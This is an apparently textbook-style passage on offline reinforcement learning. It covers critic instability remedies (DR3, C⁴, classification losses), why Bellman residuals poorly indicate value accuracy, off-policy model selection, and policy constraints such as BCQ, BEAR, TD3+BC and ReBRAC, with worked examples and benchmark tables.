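The coefficient c₀ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses only the last layer's features, because computing gradients for every parameter would be slow.

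The tests on 17 Atari games used CQL and REM, which trains an ensemble of critics. The scores below are averages over the whole of training, so a method that learns a good policy but later loses it gets a low score.

| Logged data | CQL | CQL + DR3 | REM | REM + DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% (weaker play) | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

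With the DR3 penalty, scores still fell from their peak, but by less. After two million updates, CQL averaged 53.3 across six AntMaze tasks with the penalty and 31.8 without it. Most of the gain came from the medium and large mazes. This test deliberately trained CQL for much longer than usual and at three times the usual learning rate, so it measures resistance to overtraining more than the best score either version can reach.

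Yue and colleagues later tried the penalty on AntMaze with Diffusion-QL. They searched thoroughly for a good coefficient but found no substantive improvement in stability or performance. The two results aren't directly comparable, because CQL holds down its estimates by other means, while Diffusion-QL's values often diverged on these tasks. Divergence depends on the slopes in every layer, so a penalty on the last layer may be too weak to stop it.

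### Loss of feature rank

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues had found a related problem earlier, in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They measured how many independent directions a critic's features use. They put the features of many state-action pairs into a matrix, one row per pair, and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the features vary along each direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that make up at least 99% of their total. If the values are 90, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first two make up 99.5%, so the effective rank is 2.

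On offline Atari data, the effective rank fell after an initial period of learning, often to between 20 and 100 for critics with 512 features. Neither CQL nor four times as much data with broader coverage prevented the fall. In a small gridworld where the researchers could compute the optimal values, the features became steadily worse at representing those values as the rank fell.

They then changed one part of training at a time. The rank still fell when they restarted the network from scratch before each round of fitting, and when they evaluated a fixed policy instead of improving one. It did not collapse when they trained on observed returns, which suggests that bootstrapping causes the collapse.

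Policies generally got worse as the rank dropped, but this is a correlation, and *DR3* warns that a higher rank may not always mean a better solution. The DR3 penalty usually prevented the collapse even though it contains no term for rank. It improved CQL's median Atari score by 31.5%, compared with 14.1% for a penalty applied directly to the singular values. These results make low rank look more like a symptom of co-adaptation than a separate cause of failure.

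### Covariance between successive estimates

Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the TD error is zero. They start by splitting the mean squared TD error δ into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

On several benchmarks, the gradient of the whole loss pointed mostly in the direction of the variance's gradient. To see what reducing the variance does away from the data, they consider small random shifts in the critic's inputs. Let u be the resulting change in Q(s,a) and u′ the change in Q(s′,a′). The variance of the TD error is then approximately

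Var(δ) ≈ γ²Var(u′) + Var(u) − 2γCov(u′,u)

The last term is the cross-covariance, so training can lower the loss by making u and u′ rise and fall together. For example, if both variances are 1 and γ = 0.99, the total is 1.98 when the changes are uncorrelated and 0.20 when their correlation is 0.9. The loss falls by 90% even though neither estimate has become less sensitive to the shift. As in *DR3*, the harmful term has a minus sign and links the two sides of the Bellman equation.

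Qiao and colleagues consider the other two terms helpful, because minimising them makes the critic less sensitive to small shifts. But in their experiments, larger values of these terms were associated with better scores, which doesn't fit that explanation well. A smaller cross-covariance was also associated with better scores, as they predicted. Their analysis uses logged next actions and treats the shifts as a stand-in for missing data, so it doesn't explain why offline SARSA and TD-learning behaved differently in the Atari experiment.

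C⁴ groups transitions by the critic's slopes at the current and next pairs, then draws each training batch from a single group. The total cross-covariance is the average covariance within groups plus the covariance between the groups' means. For example, two equally large groups might have average slopes of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) at the current and next pairs, with no covariance inside either group. A mixed batch would then have a covariance of about 1, and a batch from one group would have a covariance of about 0. C⁴ also penalizes the covariance that remains within each batch.

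The grouping doesn't change how often training uses each transition, so for a given critic, the TD loss has the same average gradient as under ordinary random sampling. Any benefit from the grouping itself must come from the order and noise of the updates, or from how the grouping interacts with the penalty.

The main tests used only 10,000 transitions per task:

| Task group | C⁴ | Best competing method |
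|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (20 datasets) | 75.7 | 57.2 |
| AntMaze | 27.0 | 22.0 |
| Maze2D | 126.9 | 120.6 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 21.6 | 23.1 |

Qiao and colleagues also added C⁴, DR3 and layer normalisation separately to CQL and TD3+BC. C⁴ gave the largest and most consistent gains, while the other two helped moderately or only on some tasks.

### Predicting value bins instead of a number

Another approach replaces the squared loss. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) divides the range of possible values into bins and trains the critic to predict a probability for each bin. The critic's estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by these probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and a target distribution, as in classification.

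Methods differ in how they turn a Bellman target into probabilities. For the target of 60.4 from the earlier worked example, with bins one unit apart, the two-hot method puts 60% on bin 60 and 40% on bin 61, which preserves the average exactly. HL-Gauss instead centres a bell curve on 60.4. With the usual width of 0.75 bins, it puts about 44% on bin 60, 38% on bin 61, 11% on bin 59 and 7% on bin 62, with small amounts further out. C51, an older method, predicts the distribution of returns and builds its target from the whole distribution predicted at the next state.

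Farebrother and colleagues tested these losses with CQL on 17 Atari games, using 10% of the logged data. Performance declined with long training under the squared loss. HL-Gauss and C51 remained generally stable and scored higher, and HL-Gauss scored highest. HL-Gauss also did better in larger offline tests. A 60-million-parameter critic trained on 500,000 simulated robot episodes reached 67% higher peak performance with HL-Gauss than with the squared loss.

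Predicting bins also keeps every estimate between the lowest and highest bin, so the values can't diverge. But this limit doesn't explain the gains on Atari, because a critic with the same bins and a squared loss did no better than an ordinary one. The features may be part of the explanation. When the researchers froze the features of critics trained with fresh data and trained a new final layer, the features learned with classification losses gave better results.

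Most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared under offline SARSA. Farebrother and colleagues interpret this as evidence that classification works better when targets shift as the policy changes. However, offline SARSA also removes out-of-sample actions, and *DR3* found co-adaptation when such actions were used, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Classification is not a safe replacement in every offline algorithm. Tarasov, Brilliantov and Kharlapenko (2024), in *Is Value Functions Estimation with Classification Plug-and-play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, substituted HL-Gauss for the squared loss in three methods and left their other settings almost unchanged. LB-SAC, the one not yet introduced, uses an ensemble of critics and large batches. The average D4RL scores, with the squared loss first, were:

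| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze | Adroit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 81.2 → 80.6 | 76.8 → 89.4 | 58.6 → 57.8 |
| IQL | 74.1 → 61.6 | 60.8 → 16.5 | 37.1 → 50.3 |
| LB-SAC | 74.9 → 57.8 | 3.0 → 6.8 | 31.6 → 20.4 |

With the classification loss, ReBRAC diverged less and performed better on AntMaze, but those runs also used larger batches than the original, so the loss may not explain all of the gain. Tarasov and colleagues suggest that ReBRAC tolerates the switch to classification because it relies mainly on keeping the policy close to logged actions, which the new loss doesn't affect. They also found no consistent advantage for classification when they added layers to the simple networks common in offline learning. *Stop Regressing* reported its gains from scaling with other architectures, such as transformers.

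The range of the bins is also difficult to choose. Tarasov and colleagues set it from the lowest and highest returns in the log, and all three methods then lost more than half their score on HalfCheetah data from random behaviour. One likely reason is that a policy much better than the logged behaviour has values above the highest bin, and the critic can't represent them. Widening the range often improved results, though sometimes narrowing it did.

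## Why the Bellman residual grows, and how little it says about accuracy

The critic's loss is the easiest quantity to monitor during offline training, and it often rises. The rise can be harmless, or it can mean that the value estimates are getting worse. A low loss doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a critic can satisfy the Bellman equation on every logged transition and still have large value errors.

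### Why the measured loss rises

The Bellman residual grows partly because the value estimates do. Critics usually start with estimates near zero, which then grow towards the true values. If TD errors stay at 2% of the estimates, the mean squared loss is 0.04 when the estimates are around 10 and 4 when they are around 100. Dividing the loss by the square of a typical estimate removes this effect.

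Updating the actor can also raise the loss, because it changes the targets. As the actor moves away from the logged actions, the targets depend more on value estimates based on little data.

Finally, an update at one state-action pair can move another pair's target further than it moves the estimate. In the worst case, this becomes the self-excitation that makes a critic diverge. Freezing the actor while continuing to train the critic helps separate these last two causes. If the rescaled loss then falls, changes in the actor were probably the main problem.

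Training code usually reports the critic's error against a target computed from a delayed copy, not the critic's own residual. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) call this the fixed-target error, and they call the error between a critic and its own target the variable-target error. The two can differ greatly. In the one-weight example of divergence, regression fits each fixed target exactly, so the reported loss falls to zero before each refresh of the delayed copy, yet the weight nearly doubles from one refresh to the next.

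### The policy's distance from the data

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound on the loss that depends on how far the actor has moved:

lowest achievable loss ≥ μ E[ ‖π(s′) − π_β(s′)‖² ]

Here π(s′) is the learned policy's action, π_β(s′) is the behaviour policy's action, and μ measures how much the critic's slope with respect to the action varies.

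The proof starts from the fact that, in ordinary regression, the best estimate for a state-action pair is the average of its targets, so the remaining loss is their variance. Each target equals the target under the behaviour policy's action plus γD, where D = Q(s′,π(s′)) − Q(s′,π_β(s′)). D is roughly the critic's slope times the distance between the two actions. If the slope differs between possible next states, D varies too, and its variance grows with the square of the distance.

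For example, suppose two next states are equally likely, and the critic's slopes there are 2 and 6. If the policy's action is 0.5 away from the logged one, D is 1 or 3, so its variance is 1. If the action is 1 away, D is 2 or 6, and its variance is 4.

The bound assumes that the slope varies in every action direction, since otherwise μ is zero. It also assumes that the variance of D outweighs any negative covariance with the rest of the target, which the proof justifies only for large distances. The proof treats the distance as if it were the same at every possible next state, and the final formula omits a factor of γ².

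The most restrictive requirement is randomness. If the environment and the policy are deterministic, each state-action pair has only one possible target, so the variance and the bound are both zero. This holds for a deterministic actor on the MuJoCo locomotion tasks, the source of many of the paper's test results. Even where the bound applies, a critic that reaches it has zero residual with respect to its fixed targets, and the remaining loss is noise in those targets.

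The proposed remedy, PAR, changes the imitation penalty in methods such as TD3+BC. An ordinary penalty pulls the actor towards every logged action, including poor ones. PAR replaces the logged action in the penalty with one chosen by a slowly updated copy of the actor when the copy's action lies closer to the direction in which the critic's value rises fastest.

To limit drift, PAR gives each replacement action â a weight:

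w = exp(−|Q(s,â) − V(s)| / (τσ(s)))

V(s) is the average value of the logged actions in that state, σ(s) is the spread of those values, and τ is a setting. With τ = 0.5, an action whose value is σ(s) from the average gets a weight of 0.14, and one at 2σ(s) gets 0.02. The rule can't distinguish an overestimated action from one that really is much better, so it reduces the weight of both.

PAR raised TD3+BC's average score on nine locomotion datasets from 75.3 to 87.7. Replacing actions without the weight gave 74.3, so the gain depended on the weight. The researchers set τ separately for different kinds of locomotion data, and its value affected the score on some of them. On one Hopper dataset, the score was 66.2 at τ = 0.1, 101.8 at 0.5 and 70.5 at 2. These results support limiting the actor's drift, but they don't test the bound itself.

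### How value errors cancel

If the aim is accurate values, the more important question is whether a small residual means a small value error. Fujimoto and colleagues examined this in their 2022 paper. Write the critic as Q = Q^π + e, where e is the value error, and substitute this into the definition of the residual:

residual = Q(s,a) − E[r + γQ(s′,a′)]

= Q^π(s,a) − E[r + γQ^π(s′,a′)] + e(s,a) − γE[e(s′,a′)]

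The terms containing Q^π cancel by the Bellman equation, which leaves

residual = e(s,a) − γE[e(s′,a′)]

The Bellman residual is the value error minus the discounted value error at the next state-action pair. If both errors have the same sign, they partly cancel.

At γ = 0.99, a critic that is too high by 100 everywhere has a residual of 100 − 99 = 1. A second critic is wrong by +1 or −1 at random, independently at each state-action pair. If the next pair is certain, the size of its residual is 0.01 when the two errors have the same sign and 1.99 when they differ, which also averages 1. The mean squared residual is 1 for the first critic and 1.98 for the second, so the first critic scores better even though its errors are 100 times as large.

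The data in this example include every relevant state-action pair, but with an average absolute residual of 1, the average absolute error in the value estimates can still be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

Even this limit no longer holds when transitions are missing from the log. Suppose all rewards are zero, state s₀ leads to s₁, and the log contains only that one transition. The true values are zero. If γ = 0.99 and the critic values s₀ at 99 and s₁ at 100, the residual on the log is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. The residual is also zero for any other value of s₀, as long as the value of s₁ is that number divided by γ. A critic can also be exactly right about s₀ and still have a large residual there because its estimate for s₁ is wrong. The same problem arises whenever the policy can get from a logged state-action pair to one that isn't in the log.

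### Residual minimisation against fitted Q-evaluation

Fujimoto and colleagues tested both problems on five MuJoCo tasks. The policy to evaluate was a fully trained TD3 agent, and the logs came from noisier versions of it. At a noise level of 0.1, the agent took a uniformly random action 10% of the time and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its other actions. The researchers trained one critic by fitted Q-evaluation and another by Bellman residual minimisation, in which the gradient also changes the value estimate for the next state.

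The results below are for a noise level of 0.1. The residuals are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the average true value.

| Task | Minimisation: residual | Minimisation: value error | Fitted Q: residual | Fitted Q: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1375.71 | 0.13 |
| Hopper | 3.50 | 0.47 | 17.56 | 0.03 |
| Walker2d | 2.10 | 0.37 | 88.75 | 0.04 |
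| Ant | 5.36 | 0.81 | 838.39 | 0.11 |
| Humanoid | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |

On HalfCheetah, fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman residual almost 700 times as large as residual minimisation's, but about a third of the value error. It also had the lower value error at every other noise level on every task. For residual minimisation on HalfCheetah, raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the residual from 2.02 to 0.09 but increased the value error from 0.36 to 0.50.

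To separate the effect of cancellation from that of missing data, the researchers also trained critics on a single complete run of the policy they were evaluating. On HalfCheetah, residual minimisation gave an average absolute residual of 0.41 and a value error of 23.39, while plain regression on the observed returns gave a residual of 2.76 and a value error of 2.75. Across the five tasks, the value error was 38 to 77 times the residual for residual minimisation and 0.7 to 1.5 times the residual for regression on returns.

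The residual was more informative when only critics trained by residual minimisation were compared and both errors were measured on data from the evaluated policy. The correlation between the two errors was then 0.74 to 0.99. On data with a noise level of 0.1, it was negative on all five tasks. For fitted Q-evaluation on the same noisy data, it ranged from −0.90 on Walker2d to 0.85 on Hopper, so a practitioner couldn't tell whether a lower residual meant a more accurate critic. The training loss of fitted Q-evaluation was no better a guide to accuracy.

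### Why imitating the operator works better

Fitted Q-evaluation approximates the Bellman operator, an update that shrinks the largest value error when applied to every state-action pair. When the log is incomplete, a round still reduces the largest error on logged pairs if the estimates at the next pairs are accurate enough. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the largest error on logged pairs is 20, and the largest error at the next pairs is 15. After a round that applies the update exactly, no logged pair has an error above 0.99 × 15 = 14.85. If the largest error at the next pairs were 25, the bound would be 24.75, and the largest error on logged pairs could grow.

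Residual minimisation can reduce its loss by making the next state's estimate worse. Suppose that, in the two-state log, a table starts with estimates of 50 for s₀ and 5 for s₁. Fitted Q-evaluation keeps the target fixed and changes only the estimate for s₀, to 4.95. Residual minimisation moves both estimates until they agree, at about 27.2 and 27.5. Both methods reach a residual of zero, but residual minimisation ends with a much larger error at s₀. If the starting values were swapped, fitted Q-evaluation would have the larger error at s₀, with an estimate of 49.5 compared with about 27.5 for residual minimisation. Keeping the target fixed therefore helps only when the target is the better estimate.

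A neural network estimates a missing pair by generalising. It therefore has to generalise well while it is still training, which Fujimoto and colleagues suggest is one reason these methods are so sensitive to their settings.

### The double-sampling problem

The MuJoCo tasks are deterministic, so each TD error equals the residual. In a random environment, squaring TD errors introduces another problem. As van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, write it:

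mean squared TD error = mean squared residual + mean variance of the target

The variance depends on the critic because the target contains the critic's estimates. Minimising the whole sum therefore favours critics that give similar values to all possible next states.

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the episode then ends with a reward of 0 in A or 100 in B. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct critic values the action at 49.5, A at 0 and B at 100. Its TD error on the first step is either +49.5 or −49.5, so its squared errors total about 2,450 per episode. If the critic instead valued A at 25 and B at 75, the total would be only about 1,240, even though both values would be wrong by 25.

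Two independent outcomes of the same state and action would solve this, because the product of their TD errors equals the squared residual on average. But a log with continuous states almost never contains such a pair. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the problem in training, since the variance of a fixed target doesn't depend on the critic being fitted.

Zitovsky and colleagues instead estimate the residual by training a separate regression for each candidate critic. The regression predicts the critic's average target, and they compare the critic with that prediction on held-out data. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that choosing a model for this regression is another selection problem. Zitovsky and colleagues point out that the regression's targets are fixed numbers, so ordinary held-out error can guide the choice.

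Their method selected good policies on several tasks with discrete actions, including Atari games, where some competing methods did no better than chance. They attribute earlier failures partly to inaccurate estimates of the residual and partly to poor coverage. If every state-action pair makes up at least a share ψ of the log, they prove that the distance from the optimal values is at most the residual divided by (1−γ)√ψ, with both errors measured as root mean squares. For ψ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10,000 times the residual. So the residual can be a useful guide when the data are broad and the candidates are already accurate. This is compatible with Fujimoto and colleagues' results on narrower logs.

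### What to monitor without a simulator

The clearest warning is an estimate that must be wrong because it exceeds the largest possible return. For rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 100. Knowing more about the task can lower it, to about 39.5 if at most 50 steps remain, or to 1 if the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. An estimate below the limit may still be wrong.

Another useful check is to record the critic's values on a fixed set of logged state-action pairs throughout training. At γ = 0.99, a rise of 10 in every estimate changes the residual by only 0.1, so the drift is much easier to see in the values. If the values keep rising after the policy has stopped changing much, something is probably wrong.

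The logged returns provide a reference level for the critic's values. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compares the critic's average value at the start of an episode with the average logged return of −1.36, and evaluates each run at the training step where the two are closest. This catches gross overestimation, but a policy that improves on the logged behaviour should have a higher value, so the rule can also pass over training steps where the policy has really improved.

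When several critics are trained, the spread of their estimates for the policy's actions is a third signal. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) uses ten critics and subtracts a multiple of their spread from the target on most of its tasks, so recording the spread takes almost no extra work. A large spread is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but a small one is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because critics trained on the same log can make the same mistake.

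### How well offline signals rank policies

These checks can rule out a bad critic, but they don't settle which policy to deploy. The easiest method is to pick the policy whose critic gives the highest value. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trained policies to decide how long buses should wait at stops, the average critic value at the end of training had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual return. The policies fell into a good group and a bad group, which the critic value separated well. That split may account for much of the correlation, so the result is weaker evidence that critic value can rank the good policies. Picking the highest estimate also favours policies whose value is overestimated, just as taking a maximum over actions favours overestimated actions.

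Fitted Q-evaluation instead trains a new critic for each finished policy. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) uses it to choose between saved versions of a robot navigation policy without further trials. But in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raise the problem of how to tune the evaluation method's own settings, such as its network and learning rate. They also found that fitted Q-evaluation often diverges on policies trained with CQL.

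Van der Laan and colleagues address this second problem, choosing among several candidate critics for the same policy. They score each candidate Qᵢ against every other candidate Qⱼ by averaging

(Qᵢ(s,a) − Qⱼ(s,a)) × (TD error of Qᵢ)

over held-out transitions. The TD error isn't squared, so random noise in the target averages out. If Qⱼ happens to be correct, the first factor is Qᵢ's value error. For the two critics in the cancellation example, the score against the true values is 100 × 1 = 100 for the constant error and 1 on average for the random one, so it distinguishes them where the residual couldn't. The method subtracts a penalty that limits the influence of poor comparison critics, then picks the candidate whose worst score is lowest.

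LSTD-Tournament, which Liu and colleagues proposed, multiplies the TD error by the candidates' own values instead of their differences. These are the average errors in the estimated value of a policy after selection by each rule:

| Selection rule | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | D4RL data, four environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
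| Pairwise differences | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |

The Hopper errors are in units of return. The D4RL errors are fractions of the gap between the best and worst reference policies, so even the best rule was off by more than half that gap. Errors that large make it hard to rank policies, unless the errors are similar for every policy. The new scores don't solve the missing-data problem either, since the residual and every score are zero in the two-state log. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) also found that ranking candidates by a Bellman criterion can give a different order from ranking them by value error.

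In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) instead evaluate policies without the Bellman equation. They train an ensemble of models to predict the environment's rewards and next states, run the policy inside each model, and use the median return as the estimate. On logs they collected for broad coverage, the average error was 120 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for fitted Q-evaluation. The HalfCheetah figure leaves out small datasets on which their diagnostic flagged the models as unreliable.

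They also used the predicted returns to choose settings for existing offline algorithms. The predictions had a strong, statistically significant correlation with actual returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. They compared methods on ten tasks. Their method produced such a correlation on six, fitted Q-evaluation on four, and three methods that reweight the logged data on one at most.

Practitioners can use the spread of returns across the models as a warning before deployment. For HalfCheetah, the spread was wide when the dataset was small and narrowed as data were added. For Hopper, it stayed wide even though the median was fairly accurate, so a cautious practitioner might have rejected a policy that would have performed about as predicted.

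## Keeping the learned policy close to the logged actions

The learned policy chooses the next action a′ in each Bellman target. If it stays close to the logged actions, the targets rely mostly on estimates that the critic has learned from data. In the earlier worked example, the target network's estimate was 60 for the actor's choice and 52 for the logged action. If the policy could choose only the logged action or a similar one with an estimate of 53, the target would fall from 60.4 to 53.47.

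Constraining the learned policy to stay close to the logged actions keeps most of the critic's errors on unsupported actions out of the targets, but it doesn't make the critic better at judging those actions. It can also rule out good actions that the log doesn't contain. The 2019 bound on lost return expresses this trade-off with separate terms for poor coverage and for excluded policies.

### Matching probabilities or staying within the support

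Distribution matching requires the learned policy to choose each action about as often as the behaviour policy did. A support constraint only requires it to avoid actions that the behaviour policy rarely or never took.

Kumar and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the difference between a support constraint and matching the logged probabilities matters most when the behaviour policy is close to uniform. Suppose the behaviour policy picks each of ten actions 10% of the time, and one action is worth 10 while the others are worth nothing. The log has plenty of evidence about all ten. Under a support constraint, the learned policy can always take the best action and earn 10. If it has to match the logged probabilities, it earns 1 on average.

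Many methods use a penalty instead of a strict limit, often the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy that best balances the critic's values against this penalty:

π(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) × exp(λQ(s,a))

Here π_β is the behaviour policy, and a larger λ means a weaker constraint. Suppose all actions are equally good, but the critic overrates one by 8 relative to the others, and the behaviour policy takes that action 0.1% of the time. At λ = 1, the learned policy takes it 75% of the time. Reducing λ to 0.5 lowers this to 5%, but it also makes the policy less likely to choose actions that really are better. If one of ten equally common actions is better by 1, the policy chooses it 23% of the time at λ = 1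 and only 15% at λ = 0.5. A support constraint could exclude the rare action and still let the policy always choose the better common one.

### BCQ

Fujimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced batch-constrained Q-learning. Its tabular form is ordinary Q-learning with the maximum taken only over actions logged at the next state s′. They prove that, with suitable learning rates and enough updates, this form converges to the best policy that uses only logged actions. The proof assumes that the environment is finite and deterministic, and that every next state in the log also has a logged action unless the episode ended there.

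The paper concludes that this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any logged state, which is true if the log contains every action the behaviour policy might take. Suppose instead that the behaviour policy takes an action worth 100 on 5% of visits to a state and an action worth 0 on the rest, but the log contains only the second action. The behaviour policy then earns 5 on average, while the learned policy earns 0.

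With continuous states, exact repeats are rare, so the deep-learning version, BCQ, uses a generative model that learns to produce actions similar to the logged ones. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. The generative model proposes n actions for the current state.
2. Another network shifts each action by at most Φ to increase the critic's estimate.
3. The policy takes the shifted action with the highest estimate.

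BCQ imitates the logged actions when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning with many proposals and a very large Φ. It generates the candidates for a′ in the target by the same steps, and averages two critics' estimates of each with more weight on the lower one.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the three kinds of log described earlier and on 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted randomly 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on all four, and its value estimates were stable. It clearly outperformed the noisy expert, while plain imitation did poorly.

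### BEAR

Kumar and colleagues argued that BCQ stays too close to the logged behaviour. Their BEAR algorithm aims for a support constraint, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares a few actions x from the learned policy with a few actions y from the behaviour policy:

MMD² = average k(x,x′) − 2 × average k(x,y) + average k(y,y′)

The kernel k measures how similar two actions are, and can be close to 1 for nearly identical actions and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two sets of actions overlap closely, the terms nearly cancel and the MMD is small, but if the sets are far apart, the middle term is close to zero and the MMD is large. In simulations with small samples, the MMD depended mostly on where the behaviour policy's actions lay, and less on how often each occurred. Limiting the MMD therefore roughly keeps the learned policy within the behaviour policy's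 support, but does not guarantee it.

The actor maximises the lowest estimate from several critics while keeping the average MMD below 0.05. Dual gradient descent enforces this limit by automatically increasing the weight on the MMD when the MMD is above the limit and reducing the weight when the MMD is below it. The user still has to choose the limit.

On a million transitions from a partly trained policy, BEAR beat BCQ and plain TD3 by large margins, while BCQ often did about as well as imitation. A KL constraint did worse than MMD on this kind of data, even after careful tuning. Computing the MMD from about four samples worked slightly better than using ten, which fits the idea that a looser measure helps. BEAR's performance still sometimes declined during long training runs.

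BEAR's advantage over BCQ doesn't appear in a more recent comparison. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list higher scores for BCQ than for BEAR on 13 of 15 D4RL datasets. They ran BCQ themselves but took BEAR's scores from another paper, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. The argument for support constraints is still sound, but these results give reason to doubt that BEAR's version works better than BCQ in practice.

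### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a much simpler constraint could work well. Their method, TD3+BC, adds a behaviour cloning term, which rewards imitation, to TD3's actor update. The actor maximises the average over the log of

λQ(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

*SelfBC* (2024) describes the critic's training as unchanged from TD3, so the imitation term affects the targets only by changing the actor.

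The size of Q depends on the rewards, but the squared distance doesn't. With actions between −1 and 1, it is at most 4 for each component of the action. To keep the two terms in proportion, Fujimoto and Gu set

λ = α / average |Q(s,a)|

with α = 2.5. If the average estimate is 50, λ is 0.05. Increasing the estimate by 10 then adds 0.5 to the objective, which is enough to justify moving one motor's torque by about 0.7 from its logged value. If all rewards were ten times larger, λ would be a tenth as large and the trade-off would be the same. The average covers only logged actions, though, so this scaling gives little protection when the critic overrates only the missing ones.

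TD3+BC scored a total of 979 on 15 D4RL datasets, compared with 764 for CQL, 595 for imitation and 975 for Fisher-BRC, a more complicated method. It trained in 39 minutes, while the other two offline methods took over two hours and over four hours. Its weakest result relative to Fisher-BRC was on HalfCheetah data from random behaviour, where imitating the logged actions does little to teach running. It scored 10 on that dataset, and Fisher-BRC scored 32.

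Changing α to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but scores fell on some tasks at 1 or 4. Fujimoto and Gu also found that the performance of policies trained offline, with either TD3+BC or the more complicated methods, varied a lot between episodes and between nearby points in training. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still uses TD3+BC's objective to introduce the basic trade-off in offline learning.

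### ReBRAC

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added several newer design choices to TD3+BC. Their method, ReBRAC, has separate penalties for the actor and the critic. The actor's penalty is β₁(π(s) − a)², and the critic's target becomes

y = r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − β₂(a′ − â′)²]

where â′ is the logged next action. If the penalty is 5 in the worked example, the target falls from 60.4 to 1 + 0.99 × 55 = 55.45. This lowers the value of actions that lead to states where the policy departs from the log.

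ReBRAC also uses layer normalisation in the critic and three hidden layers instead of two. It uses larger batches for locomotion and a discount of 0.999 for AntMaze, where rewards are rare. Tarasov and colleagues removed these changes one at a time, with the following average scores:

| Version | Locomotion | AntMaze | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 |
| No actor penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
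| No critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 |
| Same strength for both penalties | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 |
| No layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 |
| Two hidden layers | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 |
| Usual discount (0.99) | – | 21.0 | – |
| Usual batch size | 75.9 | – | – |
| TD3+BC, tuned | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 |

In ReBRAC, the actor penalty and layer normalisation mattered most, and network depth and the discount were also important on AntMaze. The critic penalty and the use of separate strengths for the two penalties made little difference, so ReBRAC's advantage over TD3+BC came mostly from its other changes.

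ReBRAC's changes to TD3+BC depended on one another. Adding only layer normalisation to TD3+BC gave an overall average of 60.2, and adding only an extra layer gave 61.9, compared with 72.2 for ReBRAC. Adding only the larger batches reduced the average to 7.9.

### Logs with several kinds of behaviour

A squared-distance penalty works badly when the log contains several good ways to do the same thing. Suppose half the logged trips steer left around an obstacle, at −0.8, and half steer right, at 0.8. Driving straight ahead, at 0, gives an average squared distance of 0.64 from the logged actions, while steering left or right gives 1.28. The penalty alone would make the policy drive into the obstacle. The critic would also have to extrapolate the value of driving straight ahead, because the log has no examples of it.

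Gaussian policies have a similar problem because their action distribution has only one peak. Dong and colleagues note that a single-peaked model of the logged actions can also make well-supported actions look unsupported, so a constraint based on it can push the policy away from good data.

A diffusion policy can represent both routes. A network learns to predict the noise added to logged actions. To choose an action, the policy starts with random noise and removes it over several steps, so different starting noise can lead to the left or right route. Flow policies instead learn a velocity that moves a noise sample to an action.

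Diffusion and flow policies usually need several network evaluations per action, so training them directly on the critic's values is slow and sometimes unstable. Flow Q-learning, the 2025 method from the earlier OGBench comparison, trains a flow policy only to imitate the logged actions. It then trains a second network to produce high-valued actions in one step, and penalizes it for differing from the flow policy's action given the same starting noise.

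A better model of the logged behaviour doesn't necessarily stabilise the critic. Diffusion-QL, for example, still needed layer normalisation in its critic to do well on AntMaze.

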